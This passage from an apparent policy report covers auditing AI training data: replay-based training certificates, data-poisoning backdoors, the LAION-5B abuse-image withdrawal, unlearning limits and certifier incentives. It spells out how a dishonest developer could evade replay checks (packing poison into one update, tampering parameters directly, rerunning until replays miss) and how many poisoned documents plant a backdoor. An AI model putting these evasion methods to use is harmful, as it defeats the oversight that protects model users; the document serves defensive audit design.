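Suppose a developer uses undeclared data in *k* updates, and the system replays each update with probability *p*. Each of those updates goes undetected with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* go undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Altered updates | 0.1% replayed | 1% replayed | 5% replayed |
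|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 250 | 22% | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |

An attacker who planted 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in experiments by Souly and colleagues, might put each in a different update. Replaying 1% of updates would catch this attack about 92% of the time. Liu and Sharma say their measured detection rates match the theory almost exactly. About one attack in twelve would still escape detection, so "near-certain" seems generous for this case. Replaying 2% of updates would raise the chance of detection to 99.4%.

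The total length of the training run doesn't appear in the formula. Replaying 1% of updates catches 250 altered ones just as often in a run of 65,000 updates as in a run of 6.5 million. This helps because the number of documents needed for a backdoor also stays roughly constant as models grow.

The researchers' curves plot detection against the number of altered tokens, with the alterations spread evenly through training. A dishonest developer could instead put all 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, into a single update of 4 million tokens. The chance of catching that update is 1%. A backdoor learned all at once might fade during the rest of training, but the developer could test for this before the audited run.

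The same problem is worse in fine-tuning, where runs are short. If the developer spread 250 undeclared examples randomly over the 782 updates, they would affect about 214 updates, and replaying 1% of the run would catch the developer 88% of the time. If the developer packed them into four updates, the chance would fall to 4%. Replaying every update would solve this. It takes about as much compute as fine-tuning the model again, which is practical for a run of 782 updates.

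The formula assumes that a replay always exposes an altered update. Liu and Sharma prove this only for alterations that change the running averages, which the replay compares in full. Training on different data would normally change them, but a developer could tamper with the parameters directly and leave the averages alone. The replay could then detect the change only through the sketch and one randomly chosen parameter. If the tampering also evaded the sketch, the chance of catching an altered update would be *p* times the share of parameters changed. For 250 updates that each changed one parameter in a thousand, the guaranteed chance of detection would be about 0.25%. The sketch did much better than this in the experiments, so much of the system's security rests on testing instead of mathematical proof.

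A developer could also repeat a dishonest run until the replays happened to miss every alteration. With 250 altered updates, this would take about 12 attempts on average. To prevent this, the auditor issues a unique number for each run, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

### What the auditor has to trust

The replays run on the developer's computers, and the auditor sees only the certificate. A sealed program performs the checks and signs the records. Liu and Sharma hide how this program works and assume that the developer can't copy its secrets or change it without invalidating the certificate. This assumption is the system's weakest point, because the developer controls the machine and has plenty of time to study the program.

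The researchers did only a small security test, in which they gave the software to an AI coding agent running the Kimi K3 model and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours, but a determined developer could use many agents for months. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the sealed program is completely secure. Their design allows cryptographic proofs to replace it, but these would require much more computation. Alternatively, an auditor could ask the developer to run the sealed program on secure hardware, but would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

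The auditor must also know which parameters training started from. Pretraining starts from random parameters, which the auditor can regenerate from the seed, but fine-tuning starts from an existing model that may already contain a backdoor. The developer of the example model would therefore need one certificate for pretraining and another for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would have to start from the exact parameters that pretraining produced.

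| Approach | Largest language model shown | Reported cost | Does it expose undeclared data? | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests on checkpoints | 100 million parameters, in the comparison by Liu and Sharma | Low | Not reliably | That honest training leaves predictable traces |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each update | 13 billion, adapters only | About 1,000 times the update itself | Yes, if added after the starting point | The cryptography |
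| Proof of a score, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | An estimated 131 seconds per 512 tokens | No | The cryptography |
| Signed dataset description, by Namazi and colleagues | 8 billion | 1.45 seconds to about two minutes | No | The provider's word about what it trained on |
| Secure hardware | Size not stated | 3% to 6% more time, with only part of the software protected | Yes, if the whole run is inside | The chip and its manufacturer |
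| Recording and replay, by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Usually, depending on how many updates it affects | The sealed program |

### Open training and open weights

What an auditor can learn from a training certificate depends on what else the developer provides. Liu and Sharma distinguish two cases.

In *open training*, the auditor has both the data and the finished model, and can hash the declared dataset and compare the results with the hashes recorded during training. If a declared document is missing from the records, the developer left it out of training. If a recorded hash matches nothing in the dataset, the developer added something. This comparison provides the full proof of training data that a safety audit needs.

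With *open weights*, the auditor has the model and the certificate, but not the data. The auditor can still check the certificate's hashes for any text it already has, such as a test question, to find out whether the developer trained on it. This is much stronger evidence than membership inference. But this method finds only exact copies, so it would miss the reworded questions that caused so much trouble in contamination checks. It also can't find poisoned text that the auditor doesn't already know about, because the text can't be recovered from its hash.

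Most large developers release neither their data nor their models' parameters, but a certifier under a duty of confidentiality could inspect both. It would arrange the tokenised documents from the certified corpus in sequences as the developer did, hash the result, and check that every hash in the training records is among those hashes. The example corpus would produce about 260 billion hashes, or roughly 2 terabytes assuming eight bytes each. If they all match, the certifier could tell the auditor that the developer trained on the certified files and nothing else, without revealing the files.

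### Poison inside the certified data

All of these methods check only whether the developer followed its declared procedure on its declared data. If that data is poisoned, an honest developer will train on it and still pass, and better cryptography can't change that.

Even replaying every training update would not reveal the freelancer's hundred poisoned articles in the newspaper archive. When the system replays an update that includes one of them, it repeats the poisoned update exactly, and the results match. The same would happen if the firm that sold the 50,000 fine-tuning examples had written a hidden instruction into all of them.

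Proof of training data still makes other checks more useful. A developer could otherwise avoid a thorough search of the corpus by adding data afterwards. The proof assures the auditor that the examiners searched everything the model learned from, so an attacker has to get poisoned data past them. If each of the four links from certificate to model independently has a 90% chance of holding, making the training link certain raises the chance that all of them hold from about 66% to 73%. Proof of training data doesn't reduce the remaining doubt, which is about the identity of the files, their origin and the search of their contents.

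### Larger models and longer runs

The example model has more than six times as many parameters as the largest model that Liu and Sharma tested. They also measured speed and memory over only 100 million tokens of training on two graphics processors. The example corpus has 2,600 times as much text, and the largest developers use thousands of processors.

The overhead looks manageable if it continues to grow as it did in the tests. If pretraining the example model takes 14,000 processor-hours, an overhead of 19% would add about 2,700 hours, while zero-knowledge proofs that need a thousand times as much processor time as training would take 14 million hours. The recording system may even be well suited to large runs, because it can copy data while the processors wait for one another.

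Making replays reliable could be harder. A replay must reproduce the earlier result, but calculations spread over many processors can give slightly different results each time, depending on the order in which the software adds numbers. Liu and Sharma got identical results with and without their system in a very small run on the same hardware. Long training runs also stop and restart when equipment fails. Since an abandoned run counts as a failure, developers would need a way to resume after a breakdown without also being able to discard a run after a replay had revealed cheating.

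### Reinforcement learning

Most of these methods assume that the training data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates training text during training by attempting tasks that a program or another model scores. A certifier can examine the list of tasks in advance, but not the attempts.

The recording system could in principle handle the updates, because Liu and Sharma designed it for any update that depends only on the recorded state and inputs. A developer could record each attempt and its score as a batch of data. A replay would then confirm that those attempts and scores produce the recorded parameter changes, but not that the model wrote the attempts or that the scoring program gave those scores. A developer could insert 500 answers from a leaked test, label them as the model's work, and give them high scores.

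To rule this out, the system would also have to record and replay the writing and the scoring. That is harder if the model browses the web or uses other tools, because a website may return something different the second time. In that case, the system would need a signed record of everything the tools returned. The published experiments cover ordinary training on text, so it is not yet clear how much this would cost or how well it would work. The gap matters because test questions have already leaked into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

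### Whether developers would take part

Liu and Sharma have set up a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certificates for their training runs. The leaderboard suits academics and developers of open models, who gain credibility by showing that they didn't train on the test questions. Large companies have less reason to submit certificates, since they stand to gain less and lose more.

The hashes could be a problem for a developer facing copyright lawsuits, because anyone with a published certificate could check whether the developer had trained on a passage from a novel. Giving the certificate only to a confidential certifier would reduce that risk but not remove it.

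The company's security staff might also object, because the computers that hold the company's most valuable models would have to run a program that deliberately hides how it works. If the staff could inspect the program thoroughly, they might learn how to forge its signatures. Secure hardware avoids this conflict because its security depends on a key inside the chip, so the company and the auditor can both read the program.

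Developers also can't produce such a certificate after the fact. The system has to record each update as it happens, so a company must decide to use it before training begins. For models already in use, auditors will have to rely on whatever logs and checkpoints the developer kept.

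## Tracing and withdrawing data found to be harmful

Checks made before training sometimes miss harmful data. When somebody finds it later, the people responsible have to work out which datasets contain it, who supplied it and which models were trained on it. The LAION-5B case is a useful example. LAION-5B is a public index of 5.85 billion images on the web, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators.

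### How researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit organisation, published the index as links and captions, without the images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a user reported a caption suggestive of child abuse in August 2022, and an engineer replied seven months later. A tip from another researcher then led David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to search the index. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods:

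1. LAION's own classifier had scored each image for sexual content, so Thiel started with the links it had marked as unsafe.
2. He submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully view such images, checked the matches.
4. Thiel searched the index for images similar to the confirmed ones, because pictures of the same victims clustered together. In one segment, MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports, 27 matches led to 2,773 results.

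The Stanford team never viewed the images, because US law doesn't allow it to. It found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. A random sample of 4,000 entries would have had a 0.07% chance of including a confirmed item. Thiel considered his count far too low, since lists of known images are incomplete and many links had stopped working.

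He could do all this without LAION's permission because the index was public. Nobody outside a company can search its private training data this way, so the public might never learn of the same problem in a private dataset.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took the index down on 19 December 2023. It complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Many people already had copies, and LAION could only ask them publicly to delete or clean their copies.

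The cleaned version came out eight months later. LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in March 2023 because of the poisoning research by Carlini and colleagues. Those hashes let LAION find suspected abuse images without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside organisations had confirmed.

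If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and found the abuse images. LAION therefore used its unsafe-content scores to remove millions of other links too. One version leaves out 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the index, and a stricter one leaves out 176 million. People with old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal.

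LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images that its partners knew about, and thinks many of those links were already dead. But it matched exact hashes, so it could have missed resized copies of known images. It would also have missed images that no child-protection organisation had yet catalogued.

### What happened to the trained models

Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released in October 2022, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until the end of August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than 6 million downloads in the month before Runway removed it. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation"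 of unmaintained models.

Civitai, another model-sharing site, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives. About eight months after the Stanford report, its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company didn't know what data the model had been trained on. Other developers had less to withdraw. Google said it had used an earlier LAION dataset only for a research model it never released, and Stability AI said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset.

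Thiel called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse images. The child-safety non-profit Thorn made a similar recommendation in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) and said such models should return only after developers had rebuilt them without the abuse images. It also warned that rebuilding may not be enough, because a model can still produce abuse images by combining things it learned from lawful ones.

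### A withdrawal procedure

Suppose that a year after the model's release, the newspaper in the running example discovers that its freelancer planted a hundred poisoned articles. Withdrawing them takes five steps.

| Step | Records needed | Where they are usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the item by its hash | The hash, the source and the date of collection | Web data stored without its address |
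| List the datasets that contain it | Each dataset's list of hashes, and links to the datasets it came from | Datasets assembled from other datasets |
| List the training runs that used them | Logs naming the dataset version, and links from each model to its base model | Private models and hobbyists' fine-tuned versions |
| Notify the developers | Contact details for buyers and downloaders | Open downloads and file-sharing sites |
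| Filter, retrain or restrict | Checkpoints, the order of the training data, and a list of the model's hosts | Copies on people's own computers |

To identify the hundred articles, the newspaper can hash them and the certifier can look up the hashes in its stored list. A hash is much less useful without a source, as Amazon's experience shows. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon scanned its training data in 2025, removed suspected abuse images before training, and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to the US clearinghouse for such material. Amazon had no details of the images' origin that could help investigators, so the clearinghouse called the reports "inactionable". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that the reports didn't include the file or its hash. Amazon had also set its matching threshold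 so low that many of the reports were false alarms. The scan may have protected Amazon's models, but it couldn't help anyone remove the images from the web or warn other developers.

*Affected datasets.* Developers often build datasets from other datasets without documenting the connections. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language-model agents to search papers, web pages and code repositories for the sources of 83 popular post-training datasets. They found a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, had inherited almost 38% of the questions in a maths test, Omni-Math, although its makers never added the test directly. This method finds only documented connections. Stored hash lists would also reveal unedited copies that nobody documented. The developer's crawler may have collected the same hundred articles from the newspaper's website with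 menus and adverts that change their hashes, so the developer should also search for the articles' wording.

*Affected models.* A harmful dataset can affect people who never downloaded it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors. The centre reviewed 50 of the academic projects that had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it, and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. An investigator who contacted only people who had the dataset would have missed most of the affected projects. The developer of the example model would need to list every version it had fine-tuned from the same base.

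Dataset makers often can't tell who uses their work, which makes it hard to notify users of a problem. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) suggests making users register before they download a dataset. Public notices are a weak substitute. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study which found that three withdrawn image datasets were still available through file-sharing sites and derivatives, and that researchers had used them in hundreds of papers months after the withdrawals. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard way to announce withdrawals. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes something similar for tests, and would let governments or industry groups act if the makers have disappeared. A certifier could do the same for training data. If it kept a list of everyone who had relied on its certificate, it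 could also warn them privately.

### Working backwards from bad behaviour

The cases so far assume that investigators know which item was harmful. More often, they may know only that a model behaved strangely. Poison traceback starts from that behaviour and searches for the training data responsible.

If the investigators have worked out the trigger, they should search for it. Searching the example corpus for one phrase would take a single processor core about 35 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. The search fails if the trigger is an ordinary word that appears in millions of documents, or if the poison works like Phantom Transfer and leaves no telltale words in the text.

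*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for such cases. It divides the training data into groups that affect the model's parameters in similar ways, then approximately removes one group's influence. If the bad behaviour remains, it sets that group aside as harmless. It repeats this until only the suspected poison is left. The researchers tested the method on image and malware classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models. It could also make mistakes if the attacker planted more poison than necessary. If 500 poisoned documents fell into two equal groups, the method would wrongly set both aside, because removing either would leave 250, enough to keep the backdoor working in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

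Data attribution, a more general approach, estimates how much each training item contributed to a particular output. The most direct way is to train many models on random subsets of the data and compare the results. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) cites a study that trained three million small models to do this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Other methods estimate an item's influence from the trained model's gradients, which measure how its errors change as its parameters change. These methods need much less computation, but they rely on mathematical assumptions that often fail for neural networks, and they can still be impractical for very large models.

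### Checking an attribution with less computing power

A developer with enough computers could produce attribution scores that an auditor wouldn't have the computing power to reproduce. The developer might also have reasons to falsify them, for example to blame a supplier for a problem in its own data. Karchmer and colleagues designed a protocol that lets the auditor check the scores.

The auditor can use the scores to predict how a model trained on a given subset would behave, by adding the scores of the items in the subset and subtracting those of the items left out. The auditor could then train models on a few random subsets and measure how far the predictions are from the results. But a small error doesn't rule out cheating, because honest scores might have produced a much smaller one. In the researchers' example, a developer that pays suppliers according to their scores halves every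 score to save money. The auditor measures an error of 0.22 and can't tell that honest scores would have given an error of 0.022.

The protocol therefore compares the error of the proposed scores with the lowest error that any such scores could achieve. The auditor can estimate this lowest error without finding the scores that achieve it. The auditor sends one message and the developer sends one reply. The developer does part of the estimation, and the auditor spot-checks its work. With high probability, the auditor either gets scores close to the best possible or rejects the proposed ones, even if the developer cheats with unlimited computing power.

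The number of models that the auditor must train grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the tolerated gap between the two errors, and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Ignoring constant factors, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 100 training runs, and 0.01 requires about 10,000. A version without the exchange of messages needs 1/*ε*³ runs, which is about 1,000 and 1,000,000 for the same tolerances.

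Those numbers are still large for language models. If pretraining the example model takes 14,000 processor-hours, as assumed earlier, 100 full runs would take 1.4 million. The protocol is much more practical for the fine-tuning data, which has 1/5,200 as many tokens, so each run would take about 2.7 processor-hours and 100 would take 270.

Even the best possible scores may explain a backdoor badly. They add up each document's separate contribution, but a backdoor may need a minimum number of poisoned documents. If 250 are present and 200 would be enough, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The protocol can show an auditor that the scores are nearly the best of their kind, but not that they identify the cause.

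### What removal can achieve after training

Deleting harmful data from the dataset protects only future models. The surest way to remove its influence from an existing model is to retrain without it. If the harmful data was among the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning in less than three processor-hours, but retraining takes 14,000 processor-hours if it was in the pretraining data.

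The developer could save time by restarting from a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document, but often not much. If 250 such documents were scattered at random over 65,000 updates, the first would typically appear around update 260, when training had barely begun. The developer would save much more time if it had used the newspaper archive only in the last tenth of training.

Retraining, like filtering before training, can defeat a backdoor even if a little of the poisoned data remains. But the developer has to remove abuse images completely, for legal and ethical reasons.

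Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining by adjusting a trained model until it behaves as if it had never seen the harmful data. The evidence so far favours retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues found that practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning attack from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly generous computing budget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back when they compressed a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Developers routinely compress models this way to make them cheaper to run, so an auditor should test the compressed version too.

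A more accurate kind of unlearning uses data attribution to predict how the model would behave if it were retrained without the harmful data. But Karchmer and colleagues note that a 2024 method of this kind required training more than 10,000 models. Retraining the example model once would take far less compute.

Unlearning may still help as a temporary measure while the developer retrains. The developer could also block the known trigger, limit what the model can do, or take it offline. These restrictions work only on copies the developer controls. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face in batches, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) adds that people can share downloaded add-ons for image generators privately and run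 them offline, where no hosting site can intervene.

An auditor should verify the developer's claim that it has retrained the model. A new training certificate would let a confidential certifier confirm that the hashes of the hundred articles do not appear in the records of the new run. The auditor should also repeat the test that exposed the problem, in case the investigators blamed the wrong data.

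## Whether the certifier can be relied on

In most of the examples so far, the certifier did honest work, but the owner of the newspaper archive has little reason to insist on it. Checking who wrote 300 articles would cost $20,000 at the rates assumed earlier. If another certifier offers to check 30 articles for $2,000 and sign the same certificate, the owner saves $18,000, and a developer who buys the archive probably won't notice.

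The supplier usually pays the certifier, chooses it, and decides which files and contracts it sees. A certifier that refuses too many datasets will lose business to one that refuses fewer. Most of the damage from a false certificate falls on others, including the developer and anyone harmed by a model trained on the data, and they may never trace it to its source. A backdoor can go unnoticed for years, during which a careless certifier keeps its reputation and its low prices.

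### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had the same problem with pollution. Since 1996, its more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

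1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a common fund, set high enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

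The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Most of the changes were introduced together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing wasn't randomised.

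This evidence applies well to dataset claims that a second certifier can check by recomputing a hash, rereading a contract or searching again for copied test questions, because files don't vary from day to day as smoke does. The evidence applies less well to poisoning, because a second examiner with the same tools would probably miss the same documents. The experiment also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before it began, about a tenth of the factories had their water or power cut off at least once. Honest dataset certificates would put similar pressure on suppliers only if a bad result had consequences for them, such as lost sales.

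### Website trust seals

A certificate should raise an auditor's confidence only if sound datasets are more likely to have one than faulty datasets. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applied this test to the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. It compared the seals with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites by signing up with single-use email addresses and installing their downloads on virtual computers. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

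Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without the seal. Sites with the seal were therefore more likely to be untrustworthy, and this remained true when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Of 287 sites with a stricter seal, BBBOnLine, only 3 were untrustworthy. That sample is too small to be sure that the seal meant anything, since chance alone would produce a result that good about 7% of the time.

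TRUSTe, the website certifier Edelman studied, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It did not misstate its rules, but they set no limit on how much email a site could send, and signing up at one certified site led to 485 emails a week. Visitors assumed the seal covered conduct that TRUSTe had never promised to check. A developer might similarly mistake a licence certificate for a safety certificate.

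TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 datasets are faulty. The suppliers of 60 faulty datasets apply for certificates, along with the suppliers of 270 sound ones, because a supplier with a doubtful product has more need of a seal. The certifier passes 90% of the sound datasets and 60% of the faulty ones:

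| | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Applicants | 270 | 60 | 18% |
| Certified | 243 | 36 | 13% |
| Not certified | 657 | 64 | 9% |

The certifier has done useful work by removing 24 faulty datasets from a low-quality group of applicants. But a certified dataset is still more likely to be faulty than an uncertified one.

Nobody knows whether dataset suppliers behave this way. Someone could find out for licences by comparing the stated licences of certified and uncertified datasets with the original terms. It would be much harder for poisoning, because there is no equivalent of SiteAdvisor to show which datasets are poisoned. An auditor also shouldn't rely too much on a certifier's early record. None of TRUSTe's first 28 members, in January 1998, were untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. These figures are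 approximate because Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour.

### Doubts about security compliance reports

Technology companies often have to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses controls such as those on security and privacy. In 2026, a former client of Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, anonymously accused it of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign "certification mills", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Delve had promised to use AI agents to get clients through compliance in days instead of weeks or months, and said in January that it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

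Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, Delve replied that it conducts no audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. It also offered customers free re-audits. Even if Delve's account is accurate, auditors in its network could have a conflict of interest, because an auditor that gets much of its work through one platform has a reason not to delay that platform's customers.

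In March 2026, attackers put malicious code in two software releases from LiteLLM, a company that had reportedly used Delve. LiteLLM has since said it will seek new certificates with independent auditors. The attack doesn't prove the old certificates were unsound, because LiteLLM traced it to a compromised security scanner, which a careful auditor could also have missed.

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has raised a related concern without naming any company. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that some firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms, which risks giving different clients identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes. One such report can look fine by itself, so the AICPA now advises reviewers who suspect a problem to compare several engagements, often about five.

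An auditor could compare the certificates that a certifier has issued for different datasets. If the certifier reports the same sample size and the same findings for a newspaper archive, a code collection and a set of medical records, it probably didn't adapt its checks to any of them.

### A shortage of independent assessors

Random assignment and rechecks both require enough competent certifiers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 520 companies worked in AI assurance in the UK in 2024, in a market worth about £1 billion. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers". The roadmap explores how the government could support a high-quality market, and estimates that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if AI adoption spreads. The Starmer government,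 which published the roadmap, ended in 2026.

*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by the Certification Working Group, an international group of experts, describes the barriers more specifically. Few customers were asking for AI certificates, so few firms invested in providing them. Governments hadn't settled what certification should achieve and employed too few people who understood both AI and certification. Some firms that offered ethical evaluations of AI revealed little about their methods.

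Demand has grown since then. Illinois now requires annual audits of frontier developers, and Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The two organizations expect to launch it fully in early 2027. More demand won't solve the incentive problem if suppliers can choose and pay whichever certifier checks the least.

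### Who should pay and who should choose

Letting the supplier pay is practical because the supplier has the records and one payment covers every future buyer. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

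Charging the developer instead would only partly help. A developer wants clean data, but it also wants a certificate to show its auditor, and may prefer not to learn about a problem after paying for the data. An April 2026 post on the blog Data Leverage suggests other sources of demand, including insurers and public bodies that buy AI systems. An insurer that has to pay for the damage from a poisoned model would lose money by accepting a false certificate.

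A common fund with random assignment comes closest to the Gujarat system. Suppliers would pay into it, and an independent body would choose the certifier. This would stop suppliers from choosing a lenient certifier, but the body might assign a specialist in computer code to an archive of Japanese newspapers. It could reduce that risk by choosing at random among certifiers with the right skills. The fund would have to base its fees on the number of sources rather than charge a flat fee, because a web crawl costs far more to check than the newspaper archive.

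### Random rechecks

Suppose a certifier signs 200 certificates a year, 10 of them without doing the work, and another firm rechecks a random 40. The rechecks have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 10. If a recheck costs as much as the original work, rechecking 20% of certificates adds 20% to the total cost, or an average of $4,000 for a dataset like the newspaper archive.

Rechecks are good for catching certifiers that skip work or misreport it. They can also be done years later, with better tools, if somebody keeps the certified files. But two honest certifiers may miss the same problems, and someone has to know the right answer in advance to find out what a certifier misses.

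### Planting test items

A tester can create that knowledge by adding faulty items to a dataset and seeing how many the certifier finds. For the newspaper archive, the test could work like this:

1. The supplier sends the archive to an independent tester, who adds 50 articles containing an odd trigger phrase to a copy and keeps a list of their hashes.
2. The certifier examines the copy as an ordinary job, without knowing that it is a test.
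3. The tester counts how many of the 50 articles the certifier reported, and how many clean articles it wrongly flagged.
4. The tester reveals the list, and the certifier removes all 50 articles and signs the Merkle root of the original archive.

The supplier mustn't see the altered copy, because it could compare that copy with the original and tell the certifier where the planted articles are. The last step matters because any test articles left in the archive would actually poison it. Counting false alarms prevents a certifier from getting a perfect score by flagging everything.

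Suppose the certifier finds 45 of the 50 items. Its estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If an attacker had planted 1,000 articles of the same kind, the certifier would probably miss roughly 30 to 220 of them. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested began to work at between 100 and 250 documents, so the auditor still can't tell whether the certifier's work would have stopped the attack. If the certifier found 450 of 500 items instead, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%, and the certifier would probably miss roughly 75 to 130 of the 1,000 articles.

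A larger test gives a more precise estimate only for the kind of item planted. The 90% doesn't measure how well the certifier detects attacks like Phantom Transfer, which leave no odd words to find. A certifier would need separate scores for trigger phrases, reworded test questions, forged contracts and any other fault it claims to detect. The certifier could also learn to recognise the tester's style, so testers would have to keep inventing new items, as attackers do.

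### Access to the raw data

If the supplier picks the 300 articles that the certifier checks, the result shows only that the supplier can find 300 good articles. The certifier should first get the Merkle root of the whole archive and then choose the articles at random. The supplier must then produce those exact articles, because any substitute would fail the hash check.

This also prevents a trick that was possible in Gujarat, where factories knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their pollution controls that day. A supplier could similarly clean up the copy it shows the certifier. But the root would then match the clean copy, and a developer who received the original would find that it didn't match the root.

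Suppliers may object to giving certifiers full access because of the risks of theft and court orders described earlier. Letting the certifier work on the supplier's computers reduces the risk of theft, but the supplier could see which searches the certifier runs. A certificate based on limited access can still be useful if it states those limits.

### Liability

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, which would give them a financial reason to turn down bad applicants. At the time of his study, TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings.

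The damages could easily exceed the fee. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, retraining the example model would cost $42,000, more than twice what the certifier charged to check the archive. If ten developers had bought the archive for similar models, retraining would cost $420,000 in total, not counting harm to users. Certifiers might respond by raising prices, refusing difficult datasets or leaving the market. A developer would also struggle to prove, perhaps years later, that a particular article caused the harm and that a competent certifier would have caught the article. Edelman notes that similar claims against rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results.

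It would be easier to hold certifiers liable for false statements about their own work than for problems they missed. If a certifier claims to have checked 300 articles and the records show 30, nobody has to prove that checking the other 270 would have revealed anything. Data Leverage proposes using consumer protection law against false claims about provenance and evaluation, and the same law could be used to hold certifiers liable.

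### Accreditation

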